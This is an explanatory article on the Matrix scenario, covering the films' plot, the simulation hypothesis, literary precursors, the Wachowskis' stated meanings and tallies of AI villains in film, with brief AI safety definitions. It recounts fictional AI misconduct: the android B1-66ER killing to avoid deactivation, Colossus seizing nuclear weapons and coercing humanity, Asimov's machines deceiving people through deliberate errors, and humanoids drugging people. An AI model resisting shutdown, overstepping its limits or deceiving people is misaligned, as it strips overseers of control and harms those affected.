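# The Matrix scenario and AI safety: why stories imagine AI pacifying humans in a simulated world, and what researchers fear instead

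## What is the Matrix scenario?

The Matrix scenario is an imagined future in which machines control the world and keep humans alive and docile in a simulation that they believe is real. The name comes from *The Matrix*, a 1999 science fiction film by Lana and Lilly Wachowski. People often mention the film when discussing the dangers of artificial intelligence (AI), but researchers who study those dangers mostly expect a different outcome if things go wrong.

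### The world of the film

The story opens inside the simulation, where Thomas Anderson, a programmer known to other hackers as Neo, believes he lives in 1999. The real year is about 2199. A rebel named Morpheus offers him a choice between a blue pill, which will let him wake up in bed and carry on as before, and a red pill, which will let him learn the truth. Neo takes the red pill and wakes up in a pod, with cables running into his body and countless other people in pods around him.

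Morpheus then tells him what the rebels know of the history. In Scraps from the Loft's *The Matrix (1999)*, a transcript of the dialogue, Morpheus admits that "we don't know who struck first, us or them", but he knows that humans blackened the sky, hoping to cut off the sunlight that powered the machines. The machines won anyway. They now get their energy by growing human beings in vast fields of pods and drawing off their body heat and electricity, in combination with "a form of fusion". They liquefy the dead and feed them to the living. The physics is poor, but in the story the machines keep humans alive for this energy.

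The people the machines farm have minds and might rebel, so Morpheus defines the Matrix in one word, "control". It is a simulation of the late twentieth century fed directly into the captives' brains, so that people who might otherwise fight spend their lives going to work and paying taxes. The film never quite explains why the machines don't keep the bodies unconscious instead. The closest it comes is Morpheus's remark that "the body cannot live without the mind", which he makes to explain why people who die in the simulation also die in reality.

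The prisoners also serve as guards. Agents, the programs that police the simulation, can take over anyone who is still connected, so any passer-by could become an enemy. Morpheus warns Neo that many captives depend on the system so completely that they would fight to protect it. The few people who escape live in Zion, a city deep underground, and send crews back in to free others. The crews generally don't free anyone past a certain age, because older minds have trouble letting go of the simulated world.

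### Why the simulated world is not a paradise

Agent Smith, the film's chief villain, tells Morpheus that the first Matrix, built before the simulation of 1999, was a world without suffering and that it was a disaster. Nobody would accept it, and "entire crops were lost". Smith says some thought the machines lacked the programming language to describe a perfect human world. He believes instead that humans define reality through misery, so a happy world felt like a dream they kept trying to wake up from.

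*The Matrix Reloaded* (2003) complicates this. Neo meets the Architect, the program that designed the simulation, whose speech is so hard to follow that the fan site The Matrix 101 devotes a guide to it. By the Architect's account there was a second version, as violent and dirty as real history, and it failed too. Suffering cannot have been the missing ingredient, then. Another program, one that studied the human psyche, worked out what was: people had to have a choice. O'Connor (2003), in *Choice*, quotes the line itself, in which nearly 99.9% of test subjects accept the simulation so long as they have a choice, even if they know of it only "at a near unconscious level". (O'Connor's own theory, which comes with a smirk, is that the choice is voting.)

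Smith speaks of billions of captives, so even a tenth of one per cent comes to millions of people who refuse. To deal with them, the machines let them escape to Zion, where they can believe they are free. The machines periodically destroy Zion, and have done so five times. After each destruction "the One", the saviour promised by the rebels' prophecy, picks 23 people to start the next Zion, so the prophecy is also part of the machines' system. The only source for this account of Zion is one program, the Architect. The Matrix 101 considers whether he might be lying and decides that he has no reason to.

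In *The Matrix Resurrections* (2021), a new designer, the Analyst, has taken over. He relies on emotional manipulation because he thinks people believe what they want to believe. He gets the most energy out of Neo and his lover, Trinity, by keeping them near each other but never letting them be together. The machines never succeed, in any of the films, in pacifying people by making them happy.

### How the war began

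*The Animatrix* (2003), a collection of animated shorts, tells the history that Morpheus doesn't know. People build robots as servants, and the robots are content to serve. In 2090 an owner threatens a household android, B1-66ER, and it kills him, his pets and a mechanic ordered to deactivate it. At its trial the android pleads self-defence, saying it did not want to die. It loses, riots follow, and governments set out to destroy every robot. The survivors found a nation, Zero One, whose industry soon ruins its human competitors. The machines declare war only after the United Nations has rejected Zero One's request for membership, agreed to blockade it and, in 2148, bombed it with nuclear weapons.

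After humans darken the sky, the first people to power the machines are sympathisers who volunteer their bodies' energy. The machines then use prisoners of war, and finally create the simulation to keep them quiet. In this version, the humans struck first and the machines have a real grievance. However, the narrator is the machines' own archive, so the account comes from the side that won.

### Five claims in one story

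The scenario joins together five claims that need not go together:

1. Machines gain control of the world.
2. They keep humans alive.
3. They have a use for them.
4. They pacify them with a false world.
5. The humans do not know.

In the films themselves, some of these occur without the others. The volunteers in *The Animatrix* are useful to the machines before any simulation exists, and they know what they are doing. Cypher, the rebel who betrays Morpheus, bargains with Smith for a way back into the false world although he knows it is false. He also asks to remember nothing afterwards, so perhaps the comfort does depend on the ignorance. One can also imagine machines that take control and let humans die out, machines that keep people alive without any use for them, much as people keep nature reserves, or a comfortable false world in which no machine rules.

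A story that needs all five claims to be true can be no more likely than the least likely of them. If, for illustration, each claim had an even chance of being true given the ones before it, the whole story would have a 1 in 32 chance, or about 3%. But because the claims are separate, showing that human batteries are absurd rules out only one use for humans and doesn't make it less likely that machines gain control. The claims are tested one by one in later sections.

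### The simulation hypothesis and other neighbours

People often confuse the scenario with the simulation hypothesis, that "we are living in a lifelong computer simulation", as the philosopher David Chalmers puts it in *The Simulation Hypothesis*. The best-known argument about it comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who argued in *Are you living in a computer simulation?* (2003) that at least one of three things is true: humanity will very probably go extinct before it reaches a "posthuman" stage of mature technology, posthuman civilisations hardly ever run many simulations of their own history, or we are almost certainly living in a simulation.

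The argument compares the number of simulated people with the number of unsimulated ones. Suppose that one civilisation in a hundred matures, that one in a hundred of those simulates its ancestors, and that each of these runs a million simulations. On average there are then a hundred simulated histories for every original one. If the histories hold similar numbers of people, someone who cannot tell from the inside which kind they live in should put the chance of being simulated at about 99%. This conclusion can be avoided only if very few civilisations mature or very few of the mature ones run simulations, which are Bostrom's other two possibilities. He thinks a mature civilisation could run enormous numbers of simulations. In *Why Make a Matrix?*, Bostrom (2005) estimated that one planet-sized computer could simulate the entire mental history of humankind using less than a millionth of its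 power for one second.

Some critics of the argument doubt that simulated people would be conscious, in which case they should not be counted. The physicist Sabine Hossenfelder holds that nobody could simulate the universe without producing measurable inconsistencies. In *The Simulation Argument FAQ*, Bostrom (2025) replies to this kind of objection that the simulators need to fill in only what somebody is looking at. He also points out that one can accept the argument and still reject the hypothesis, since the argument does not settle which of the three possibilities holds. In 2005 he thought it reasonable to give the hypothesis a probability of about 20%, but in 2025 he would commit only to a "substantial probability".

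Bostrom's simulation argument doesn't involve pacification. His simulators might be historians, artists or tour operators. The people they simulate have no bodies in pods, because it would be more efficient to simulate the brains as well, so there is nobody outside the simulation to pacify. In The Matrix, by contrast, the captors have a motive, and the captives have physical bodies and a real world to wake up in.

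That puts Neo closer to an older thought experiment, the brain in a vat, in which a scientist feeds a living brain the inputs of a world that is not there. David Chalmers (2003) makes the comparison in *The Matrix as Metaphysics*, but argues that a person who has always lived in such a simulation is not massively deceived. When Neo, bald in his pod, thinks he has hair, he is right, because he has always used the word "hair" for something made of computation, and that hair is real. If Chalmers is right, "false world" is too strong a phrase for the tables and chairs of the Matrix. It still fits the things the machines need to hide, which are the lost war, the pods and who is in charge.

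People who knowingly enter virtual reality are not deceived, unlike those trapped in the Matrix. For example, the rebels in the film load a program called the Construct for equipment and training. Neo learns to fight in such programs, and Morpheus tells him that they are simulations.

AI that spreads falsehoods also lacks most of the other parts of the Matrix scenario. A fabricated video or a persuasive chatbot can give people false beliefs, but they still live in the real world and can check what they are told. Another human is often behind the deception. The International AI Safety Report 2026 likewise treats manipulation and AI-generated content as malicious use, grouping them with cyber attacks, according to Computer Weekly. More than 100 experts wrote the report under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, according to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI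 Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*.

### AI systems and AI safety

Developers train current AI systems rather than writing their behaviour line by line. They start with a neural network, a program with billions of adjustable numbers, and run an automatic procedure that gradually changes the numbers until the network predicts text well. Further training rewards answers that people or automatic checks rate highly. The developers choose the data and the rewards, but they cannot simply read from the numbers what the system has learned to aim at.

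AI safety is the field that tries to keep AI systems from doing serious harm. Its work ranges from measuring risks to building systems that people can rely on, which, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), includes defining what a system is for and verifying that it works as specified. Misalignment is a difference between the goals an AI system pursues and those its developers or users intended.

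Loss of control is a state in which people can no longer correct, redirect or switch off the AI systems that matter. The official definitions in the International AI Safety Report and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI differ over which outcomes count and how soon to expect them. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* notes that people in policy circles often see the idea as close to science fiction, and judges that loss of control would most likely happen gradually. Superintelligence means AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly every mental task.

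Nobody has built a superintelligence as of late 2026, but in some fields AI now matches or exceeds the best human experts. In November the mathematician Levent Alpöge and Anthropic's model Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that had been open since 1859. The proof is about 17 million lines of code, according to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026). METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI, measures progress by how long a task would take a skilled person. In its original results, the length of the tasks that leading models could complete doubled every four months, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*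 that the abilities that matter for AI research are still growing fast and are becoming harder to measure. Models are weaker at tasks that require judgement. When METR asked them to design new evaluations of AI, its staff found none of the designs useful, and the models were also worse than humans at scoring philosophical arguments, Newsroom America reports.

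## Where did the idea come from, and what were its authors writing about?

Philosophers imagined people trapped in false worlds long before anyone built a computer, and by the 1960s novelists had put advertisers, soldiers and market researchers in charge of them. Machines rarely did the deceiving, and looking at who runs the illusion in each work and what they want from it shows how little of this tradition is about artificial intelligence.

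### Deception without a machine

In the *Republic*, written around 375 BC, Plato describes prisoners who have spent their whole lives in a cave, chained to face one wall. Behind them, people walk in front of a fire, hidden by a low wall, carrying objects that stick up above it. The prisoners see only the objects' shadows and hear only the echoes of voices, and they take these for the whole of reality. Plato is writing about education and what the lack of it does to people, so he never explains who chained the prisoners or why people carry the objects. He adds that if someone escaped into the daylight and came back to free the others, they would kill him if they could. Morpheus gives Neo much the same warning about the captives of the Matrix.

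In his *Meditations* (1641), René Descartes looked for a belief that he could not doubt. To test his beliefs, he supposed that a powerful and cunning demon was doing everything it could to deceive him, and that the sky, the earth and his own hands were all illusions. He did not give the demon a motive, since he needed it only for this test. He ended the First Meditation by comparing himself to a prisoner who dreams that he is free, begins to suspect that he is dreaming, and is afraid to wake up.

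When the philosopher Hilary Putnam discussed the brain in a vat in 1981, he even considered a version without the evil scientist. Perhaps, he suggested, the universe simply happens to contain vats of brains and automatic machinery that looks after them. This version has both the machines and the false world, but the machines have no motive.

### Comfort without a false world

Other writers worried about people who know where they are and have stopped minding. In E. M. Forster's story "The Machine Stops" (1909), everyone lives alone in a small underground room, and a worldwide Machine brings them food, music and conversation by screen. Vashti, who lectures to audiences she never meets, can hardly bear to travel to see her son, Kuno. Kuno climbs to the surface, which is supposed to be uninhabitable, and comes back convinced that he has seen someone living there. By this time nobody understands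 the Machine as a whole, and people have begun to pray to it. When it breaks down, they die. Forster doesn't give the Machine any plan for them. He was answering the utopias of H. G. Wells and attacking the wish to be looked after.

In Aldous Huxley's novel *Brave New World* (1932), the rulers deliberately keep people content. Ten World Controllers have them grown in bottles, sorted into castes and conditioned from infancy to like their caste's work. A drug called soma relieves any remaining unhappiness. Unlike the humans in *The Matrix*, these people are not trapped in a simulation. Mustapha Mond, one of the Controllers, explains the bargain to John, an outsider who has read Shakespeare, and John claims the right to be unhappy.

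Parts of Mond's explanation sound like the Architect's. The Controllers once settled Cyprus with 22,000 people from the highest caste and left them to run it themselves. Within six years they were fighting a civil war, and after 19,000 had died, the survivors asked for the old government back. The society of ideal people failed, as the first, perfect Matrix did. Mond also sends people who cannot fit in to remote islands, where they can think what they like without disturbing anyone. The machines use Zion in the same way, except that they eventually kill the people living there.

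The pods have a precursor too. In one of Laurence Manning's *The Man Who Awoke* stories (1933), people of the far future ask to be connected to a machine that replaces their senses with electrical impulses, so that they can live whatever life they choose. They resemble the captives in the Matrix in every way except that they volunteered. (The philosopher Robert Nozick later built a famous thought experiment, the experience machine, around a similar device.)

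Machines do take control in Jack Williamson's "With Folded Hands ..." (1947). Robots called humanoids arrive in a small American town, ordered to serve and obey people and guard them from harm. They guard people so strictly that they take over driving, cooking and anything else that might hurt someone, until people have nothing left to do. They drug those who are still unhappy or operate on their brains. The humanoids' inventor tries to stop them and fails, and after an operation he is cheerful about having failed. Williamson wrote the story soon after the atomic bombings of Japan, and he worried that people could build something with the best intentions and still cause a disaster.

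Isaac Asimov's machines in "The Evitable Conflict" (1950) are gentler. They run the world economy and make small deliberate errors to ease their opponents out of influential jobs. They do deceive people, but about things like production schedules. Neither writer's machines run a false world or want to exploit the people they look after.

### False worlds run by people

In mid-century science fiction, the false worlds are usually run by humans. In Frederik Pohl's "The Tunnel under the World" (1955), Guy Burckhardt wakes from a dream of an explosion and goes out into a town full of strangely aggressive advertising. He eventually discovers that every day is 15 June. The explosion was real and killed everyone in the town. An advertising man has copied their minds, rebuilt the town as a tabletop model, and now repeats the day to find out which sales pitch works best.

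Philip K. Dick's *Time Out of Joint* (1959) is closer to *The Matrix* in its logic. Ragle Gumm believes that he lives in 1959 and makes his living by winning a newspaper puzzle every day. It is really 1998, there is a war on, and his answers predict where the enemy's missiles will land. The government has built a town around him because he works better when he thinks he is playing a game in a more peaceful time. Like the machines that hold Neo, his captors keep him quiet in a copy of the past to get something they need from him. In Dick's *The Simulacra* (1964), a private company manufactures fake presidents under a government contract. The essay Rovira (2005) places the Matrix films in the same line of stories.

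Daniel Galouye introduced the computer in *Simulacron-3* (1964), in which scientists simulate a whole city so that their employers can do market research without opinion polls. The simulated people are conscious, and almost none of them suspect that their world is simulated. Douglas Hall, who works on the simulator, gradually realises that his own world is also a simulation, and its operators turn out to be people too. The German director Rainer Werner Fassbinder filmed the novel for television as *World on a Wire* in 1973.

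In *The Futurological Congress* (1971), by the Polish writer Stanisław Lem, the illusion is chemical. Ijon Tichy wakes in 2039, after years frozen, in a prosperous city where people take drugs for every mood and opinion. Then a friend gives him an antidote to other drugs, which are secretly released into the air. He sees that the luxurious restaurant around him is a concrete bunker and his dinner is gruel. Stronger antidotes reveal worse conditions, and eventually an overcrowded, freezing planet with no future. When Tichy confronts one of the people responsible, the man explains without shame that nobody can save the world, so they are giving it an anaesthetic.

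These deceivers want sales, military intelligence, survey data, or a quiet end for a dying civilisation. These were recognisable human purposes in an age of advertising and the Cold War. The closest example of a machine running a false world for its inhabitants is probably the computer in the Japanese animation *Megazone 23* (1985), which manages a starship whose passengers think they are living in 1980s Tokyo. But even that computer is looking after its passengers and has not defeated anyone.

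### What The Matrix joined together

The Wachowskis combined the simulated world with the robot uprising, a tradition that goes back at least to Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* (1920), and with cyberpunk, a kind of science fiction about hackers, corporations and computer networks. They took the word "matrix" from William Gibson's cyberpunk novel *Neuromancer* (1984), whose hackers plug their minds into a network of that name. The television series *Doctor Who* had already sent its hero into a computer-generated world called the Matrix in 1976.

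Each part solves a problem in the others. Winning a war leaves the machines with prisoners to keep quiet, which gives them a reason for deception that Descartes's demon lacks. The simulation lets them keep billions of captives with a handful of guards, while robots in an ordinary uprising story have to keep shooting people. And a hacker who learns that the world is made of code can break its rules and fight back, whereas a prisoner in Plato's cave can only be dragged out. Rovira finds the war unoriginal, since the *Terminator* films start from much the same premise, and thinks the Wachowskis' addition was to extend it into human consciousness.

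The Wachowskis grew up watching Hitchcock and Coppola, saw *Blade Runner* repeatedly, and spent years combining their interests in physics, Buddhism and mythology into one script, according to SlashFilm's *The Wachowskis' Pitch For The Matrix Was Like Nothing The Producers Had* (2022), which draws on a book by the journalist Brian Raftery. The producer Joel Silver has said that they showed him the Japanese animated film *Ghost in the Shell* (1995) to explain what they wanted. The idea was hard to sell. Lorenzo di Bonaventura, the Warner Brothers executive who bought the script, recalled colleagues asking him how someone could be sitting in a room and "actually living in a machine". At the pitch that helped persuade the studio, one Wachowski told the story while the other made the sound effects.

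Audiences may have needed less explanation because several films about false worlds came out at nearly the same time. SF Encyclopedia's *Matrix, The* lists four others from 1998 and 1999. In *The Truman Show*, a television producer has filmed a man since birth on an enormous set. In *Dark City*, aliens rearrange a city every night and swap its inhabitants' memories as an experiment on human nature. The players in *eXistenZ* lose track of whether they are still inside a game, and *The Thirteenth Floor* is another adaptation of *Simulacron-3*. The Wachowskis filmed part of their opening chase on a rooftop set left over from *Dark City*. *The Matrix* is the only one of the five films in which AI runs the false world.

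Nobody has a very convincing explanation for the cluster. SlashFilm points to the early web, which everyone expected to change the world, though nobody knew how. The French sociologist Jean Baudrillard argued more broadly that societies turn to stories about simulation when they have no frontier left to explore. Rovira objects that the United States had reached the Pacific before older, space-faring science fiction became dominant, so new technology is the likelier cause. New technology fits the dates better, but it doesn't easily explain *The Truman Show*, which is about television, or *The Thirteenth Floor*, whose plot was 35 years old. It is easier to say why *The Matrix* was the one that caught on. SF Encyclopedia credits its action, its look and its appeal to younger viewers, and considers its main importance for science fiction to be that it brought the themes of the written genre to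 a wider public.

### Baudrillard's complaint

Early in the film, Neo takes some illegal software out of a hollowed-out copy of Baudrillard's *Simulacra and Simulation* (1981). He opens it at the chapter "On Nihilism". Rovira points out that this chapter is the last in the real book but appears in the middle of Neo's copy, and infers that the directors put it there for viewers to notice. The Wachowskis also made the cast read the book before filming. Morpheus's phrase for the ruined Earth, "the desert of the real", comes from the book.

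Baudrillard was writing about modern society, particularly its media and consumption. He argued that images had once represented reality, then distorted it, and had now replaced it, so people lived among copies with no original. He called this the hyperreal. His best-known example is Disneyland, which he thought existed to make the rest of America look real by comparison. In his theory, nobody is hiding the truth behind these images, because there is no longer a separate truth.

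That is why Baudrillard disliked the film. He explained his objections in a 2003 interview with the French magazine *Le Nouvel Observateur*, published in English as Baudrillard and Lancelin (2004). He complained that the characters are either inside the Matrix or "radically outside it", whereas he was interested in a world where people can no longer tell the two apart. He said the Wachowskis had treated a new problem in Plato's old way, as a cave with a way out. He added that *The Matrix* was the sort of film about the Matrix that the Matrix might have produced. The directors' staff had approached him about working on the sequels, but he had found the idea inconceivable.

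Some of this criticism is unfair. Baudrillard also called the film a synthesis of others on the same theme, but two of the three he named, *Mulholland Drive* and *Minority Report*, came out after it. *The Matrix Reloaded*, which he had seen, also partly meets his objection, because the rebels in Zion are not as far outside the system as they thought. But he was right on the main point, since Neo can wake up and Baudrillard thought that nobody could.

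To help their actors understand the Matrix, the Wachowskis gave them a book by Baudrillard about the society the actors already lived in. For the origins of the scenario, that choice matters more than whether the Wachowskis understood Baudrillard.

### What the Wachowskis have said about it

Rovira reads the film as a comment on the consumer democracies of the late twentieth century, in which people have become drones who feed a system that hides this from them. The Wachowskis' other work gives this reading some support. *Carnivore*, the script that won them an agent in 1992, was about a soup kitchen that feeds the rich to the poor, so they were writing about one class living off the bodies of another well before they wrote about machines living off humans. Rovira also notes that the sequels largely drop the question of what is real and concentrate on control, and suspects that control was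 the Wachowskis' main interest all along.

Lilly Wachowski has given a more personal account. Both sisters came out as transgender women years after the first film, and in 2020 Lilly confirmed that a trans allegory had been "the original intention" (BBC, *The Matrix is a 'trans metaphor', Lilly Wachowski says*). She said the film was about the desire for transformation, "but it was all coming from a closeted point ...". *Forget the Red Pill* (Niessen, 2022) sets out the trans reading in detail. In this reading, the "splinter" that Neo feels in his mind is gender dysphoria, the distress of living as the wrong gender, and the Matrix is the system that allows only two genders. Agent Smith's insistence on calling Neo "Mr Anderson" mirrors the way hostile people use a trans person's old name. The red pill also fits this reading, because some hormone pills in the 1990s were red.

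People's memories of what they meant twenty years ago are not always reliable, and Lilly Wachowski told the same interviewers that she did not know how present her being trans had been in her mind during the writing. Keanu Reeves, who played Neo, has said that nobody introduced the idea to him when production began. The best evidence is an early draft in which a minor character called Switch was a man in the real world and a woman in the Matrix. Reeves remembers that version, according to SlashFilm's *The Meaning Of The Matrix Was Much More Direct In Early Drafts*, and thinks the studio "wasn't ready" for it. Hindsight cannot explain a draft written before the film, so it shows that gender was among the Wachowskis' subjects at the time, though not that it was the only one.

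Lana Wachowski and her co-writers later made fun of the search for a single meaning. In *The Matrix Resurrections*, Neo has designed a series of computer games called *The Matrix*, and his colleagues argue in a meeting about what the games mean. Their suggestions include trans politics, crypto-fascism and capitalist exploitation. SlashFilm takes the scene to mean that all of these interpretations are reasonable but none is enough.

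The Wachowskis reject the best-known reading of the film. Niessen recounts that the blogger Curtis Yarvin used "red pill" in 2007 for arguments against democracy, and that a misogynist forum on Reddit used it from 2012 for the supposed discovery that feminism was oppressing men. Believers in the QAnon conspiracy theory also adopted the term. When Elon Musk told his followers in 2020 to take the red pill and Ivanka Trump replied that she had, Lilly Wachowski swore at both of them. By 2025 Wachowski was more resigned. *Lilly Wachowski on right-wing misinterpretations of ‘The Matrix’* (Mouriquand, 2025) quotes her saying on a podcast, "You have to let go of your work," although she still thought the theories were wrong.

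These readers agree on almost nothing else, but they all assume that the illusion stands for something people do to one another. They take the deceivers to be corporations, feminists or the guardians of gender norms, and hardly any of them think the deceivers are computers. The film supports this reading, because the machines could have simulated any time and place, and the Wachowskis had them simulate the year in which the audience was watching. The Wachowskis also gave the machines a power source that makes no physical sense, which would be odd in a serious forecast. Together with the older stories and the reading list, this suggests that the Matrix scenario was mainly about how human societies control their members, with the machines representing the people who benefit.

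### The machines as characters

The Wachowskis were also interested in the machines for their own sake. In a 1999 web chat with fans, excerpted in the blog post *Q&A RELOADED* (2003), they joked that the idea for the film came from "designer drugs". But they also said they had already written a history of the war in some detail and hoped to tell it one day in an animated series. That became *The Animatrix*, which portrays the machines sympathetically. Besides Baudrillard, Reeves and Carrie-Anne Moss, who played Trinity, had to read *Out of Control* (1994) by the technology writer Kevin Kelly, a book about machines that evolve and organise themselves much as living things do.

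Some of the programs in the films have inner lives. Agent Smith takes out his earpiece during an interrogation to tell Morpheus in private how much he hates the Matrix, which is a prison for him too. In *The Matrix Revolutions* (2003), Neo meets two programs smuggling their small daughter, Sati, out of the machines' city because she was made for no purpose, and programs without a purpose are deleted. When Neo is surprised to hear a program talk about love, Sati's father replies that love is only a word, and what matters is the connection the word implies.

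The trilogy ends with a truce between humans and machines. By the third film, Smith has escaped the machines' control and is copying himself over every human and program in the Matrix, so Neo offers to stop him in return for peace. The machines accept and keep their side of the bargain. Niessen concludes that the enemy in these films is "bad code" such as Smith or the Analyst, rather than machines as such. He criticizes the Wachowskis for this because he thinks their hope of harmony between humans and machines is too close to what Silicon Valley already believes, and leaves the films with little to say about how technology companies treat people now.

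In the films, the Wachowskis do suggest that artificial minds could suffer, love their children, want to escape and honour a treaty. But those ideas are about whether two kinds of people could live together, and they do not depend on the pods or the simulation. The writing also keeps returning to human history. B1-66ER, the android defendant in *The Animatrix*, has a name that looks like "Bigger" with some letters turned into numbers. Bigger Thomas is the young black man whom a Chicago court condemns to death in Richard Wright's novel *Native Son* (1940).

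## Why do stories about AI so often end in enslavement?

Machines that rule over people are among the most familiar villains in science fiction, but stories about them don't necessarily end with the machines in power. Several people have now tallied what machines do in fiction and whether they succeed.

### How often do the machines enslave anyone?

The clearest case besides *The Matrix* is *Colossus: The Forbin Project* (1970). The United States gives a computer, Colossus, sole control of its nuclear missiles. Colossus links itself to its Soviet counterpart, and the two threaten to fire the missiles unless the world obeys, so they don't need a simulation to control people. In a final broadcast, Colossus promises an end to war and famine and tells its designer, Charles Forbin, that in time he will love it.

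Other famous fictional machines mostly kill people. Skynet, the military network in *The Terminator* (1984), starts a nuclear war and then hunts down the survivors, keeping a few prisoners alive for a while to load bodies. The robots in Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* kill everyone on Earth except one man.

Chris Noessel reviewed about 120 films and television series for *Untold AI* (2018), a series of posts on the blog Sci-fi Interfaces, and noted what each one implied about AI. He ranked the resulting 35 lessons by how many of the stories contained them. The lesson that AI will try to subjugate us came third, behind AI as a useful servant and evil people using AI for evil. The lessons that AI will try to eliminate us and that humans won't matter to AI came only 14th and 15th. As Noessel admits, this is one man's reading of an informal sample. A story can also count towards several lessons,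 and the ranking reflects what the machines want, whether or not they get it.

Most stories about AI don't end in enslavement. Boyd's *What 100 Years of Movies Say About the Probability of AI Doom* sorts 157 films by outcome. In 81 of them people avert the threat, in 56 AI causes no catastrophe, and in 20 the machines win. The article is a little careless, since its text also gives the number of films as 61. It also puts extinction and enslavement in the same category, so *9* (2009), in which machines have killed everybody, counts the same as *The Matrix*. But even if all 20 films ended in enslavement, that would be only about one in eight. An essay in The Conversation claims that humans mostly lose in science fiction about AI, but that seems to be wrong, at least for films.

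Two studies of plot summaries suggest that films often present AI as a threat. *The Fictional Archetypes of AI* (Peiro, Loup and Aroles, 2025) used software to group passages from the synopses of 113 films by their vocabulary. The largest group, with 27% of the text that the software could classify, was about machines that fight people, as in the *Terminator* films. A group about systems that dictate how people behave, dominated by the *Matrix* trilogy, had 12%, and one about AI in governments and armies, including *Colossus*, had 8%. Stat Significant's *How Often is AI Depicted in Movies* used a trained model to analyse more than 24,000 film summaries and found that AI characters are villains about half the time, a proportion that has hardly changed in seventy years.

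Enslavement is a common threat in AI stories, probably more common than extermination, but a rare ending. The heroes usually prevent or escape it. In *The Matrix*, it has already happened when the story begins.

### The servant who becomes the master

One explanation is that writers inherited the plot. Čapek's *R.U.R.* (1920) is named after Rossum's Universal Robots, a company that makes artificial workers out of synthetic flesh. His brother Josef suggested the word "robot", from *robota*, the Czech for the forced labour that serfs owed their lords. The company's manager, Domin, expects robots to free people from work altogether. But governments buy them as soldiers, and people with nothing to do stop having children.

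Then one of the company's scientists makes some robots more sensitive, and they start to resent their position. A robot called Radius says he does not want a master and would like to be master over people. The robots revolt and spare only Alquist, a builder, because he works with his hands as they do. They soon find they need him, because someone has burned the instructions for making robots and they cannot reproduce. Alquist can't work out how to make more, but at the end he discovers two robots who have fallen in love and sends them out into the world as a new Adam and Eve.

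The idea of an artificial servant is ancient. The Conversation lists the golden handmaids of the Greek god Hephaestus, the golem of Jewish mysticism, and the angels and demons that sixteenth-century magicians tried to summon in a special language. A magician who made a mistake in the language was believed to lose control of them, with fatal results. The literary scholar Kevin LaGrandeur has studied these artificial slaves in Renaissance literature, where their makers come to depend on servants more powerful than themselves. In Mary Shelley's *Frankenstein* (1818), the creature tells his maker, "You are my creator, but I am your master".

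The Conversation also quotes a 1950s American advertisement promising that by 1965 "slavery will be back", with robots as the slaves and no civil war over them. The essay argues that people can't hold this hope for long without worrying about it. They assume no mind would accept servitude, so if they expect machines to have minds, they also expect them to rebel. *The Animatrix* follows this plot, starting with contented servants and ending with their former masters in pods.

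A slave revolt explains why fictional machines fight humans better than it explains why they enslave them afterward. Slaves who rebelled generally wanted to be free, and sometimes wanted revenge, but they rarely set out to own their masters. The Haitian Revolution, the most successful slave revolt in history, abolished slavery, and its leaders then had most of the remaining French colonists killed. *R.U.R.*, in which the robots kill almost everyone, is closer to that than to the enslavement in *The Matrix*.

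Slave owners imagined changing places with the people they enslaved. Thomas Jefferson, who owned hundreds of people, wrote in the 1780s that "an exchange of situation" between the races was possible, and that he trembled for his country when he remembered that God was just. Stories of enslavement by machines seem to come from that fear. Despina Kakoudaki's *Anatomy of a Robot* (2014) also connects fictional robots with the history of slavery and with arguments over who counts as a person. The inherited plot can therefore explain stories of enslavement as well as revolt, but only if we also take into account the slave owners' guilty conscience.

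### Hopes that turn into fears

A broader explanation starts with what people want from AI. In *Hopes and Fears for Intelligent Machines in Fiction and Reality*, Cave and Dihal (2019) surveyed 300 fictional and nonfictional works and identified four hopes for AI, each with a matching fear.

| Hope | Fear |
|---|---|
| Immortality: AI gives people much longer lives | Inhumanity: they lose their identity |
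| Ease: nobody has to work | Obsolescence: nobody needs them |
| Gratification: AI fulfils their desires | Alienation: people no longer need one another |
| Dominance: AI gives them power over others | Uprising: AI turns against them |

In this scheme, which half of a pair people see depends on whether they feel in control. A machine that does all the work means ease to people who feel in control of it, but may mean obsolescence to those who don't. The humanoids in "With Folded Hands ...", who won't let anyone do anything dangerous, provide ease and obsolescence at once.

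A story about Descartes, probably untrue, shows how the same machine can offer one person a way around death and horrify others. According to Brewminate's *Ancient dreams of intelligent machines*, he was so distraught at the death of his daughter Francine that he had a clockwork copy of her made, and took it with him on a voyage to Sweden in 1649. When the sailors opened its casket, the mechanical child sat up, and they threw it overboard.

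Enslavement belongs to both sides of the fourth pair. People want AI for power over other people, but a machine that can dominate an enemy can also dominate its owner. In *Colossus*, the Americans build a computer to give them an unbeatable position against the Soviet Union, the Soviets do the same, and the two machines take that position for themselves. Colossus is more like a general than a servant, so the fear doesn't require a slave revolt. *From Homer to HAL*, the University of Cambridge's account of research there on AI narratives, calls the recurring pair "dominance vs subjugation", which is closer to the Matrix scenario than "uprising" is.

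The four pairs are so broad that it is hard to think of a story about AI that fits none of them, and a classification of 300 works does not by itself show which fears are most common. Skynet and the robots of *R.U.R.* also come under "uprising", although they kill people rather than rule them. The scheme explains well why people who think about powerful machines also think about losing power to them, but it does not explain why the machines would leave anyone alive.

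### What a plot needs

Writers have a reason to leave people alive, because a story needs characters and an audience usually wants at least one of them to have a chance. A hero can still defeat machines that have enslaved all of humanity, but has to stop an extermination before it happens or travel back in time to prevent it, as the heroes of the *Terminator* films do.

In *Existential Risks* (2002), Nick Bostrom warned that films, television and novels may distort our sense of which futures are realistic. Much of what people hear about the future is fiction, and writers choose futures that make good stories. Those futures become familiar, so we tend to think them more probable than they are. Bostrom called this the good-story bias.

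Bostrom asked his readers when they had last seen a film in which humankind goes extinct without warning and no other civilisation takes its place. He thought this might be much more probable than a future in which human heroes drive off an army of robots, but it wouldn't be much fun to watch. People who never see such a film may then mistake a boring scenario for a far-fetched one. To correct for this, Bostrom suggested raising one's estimate of the probability of boring disasters and lowering it for exciting ones. He added that this might raise the estimated total probability of disaster, since people have probably neglected the boring ones.

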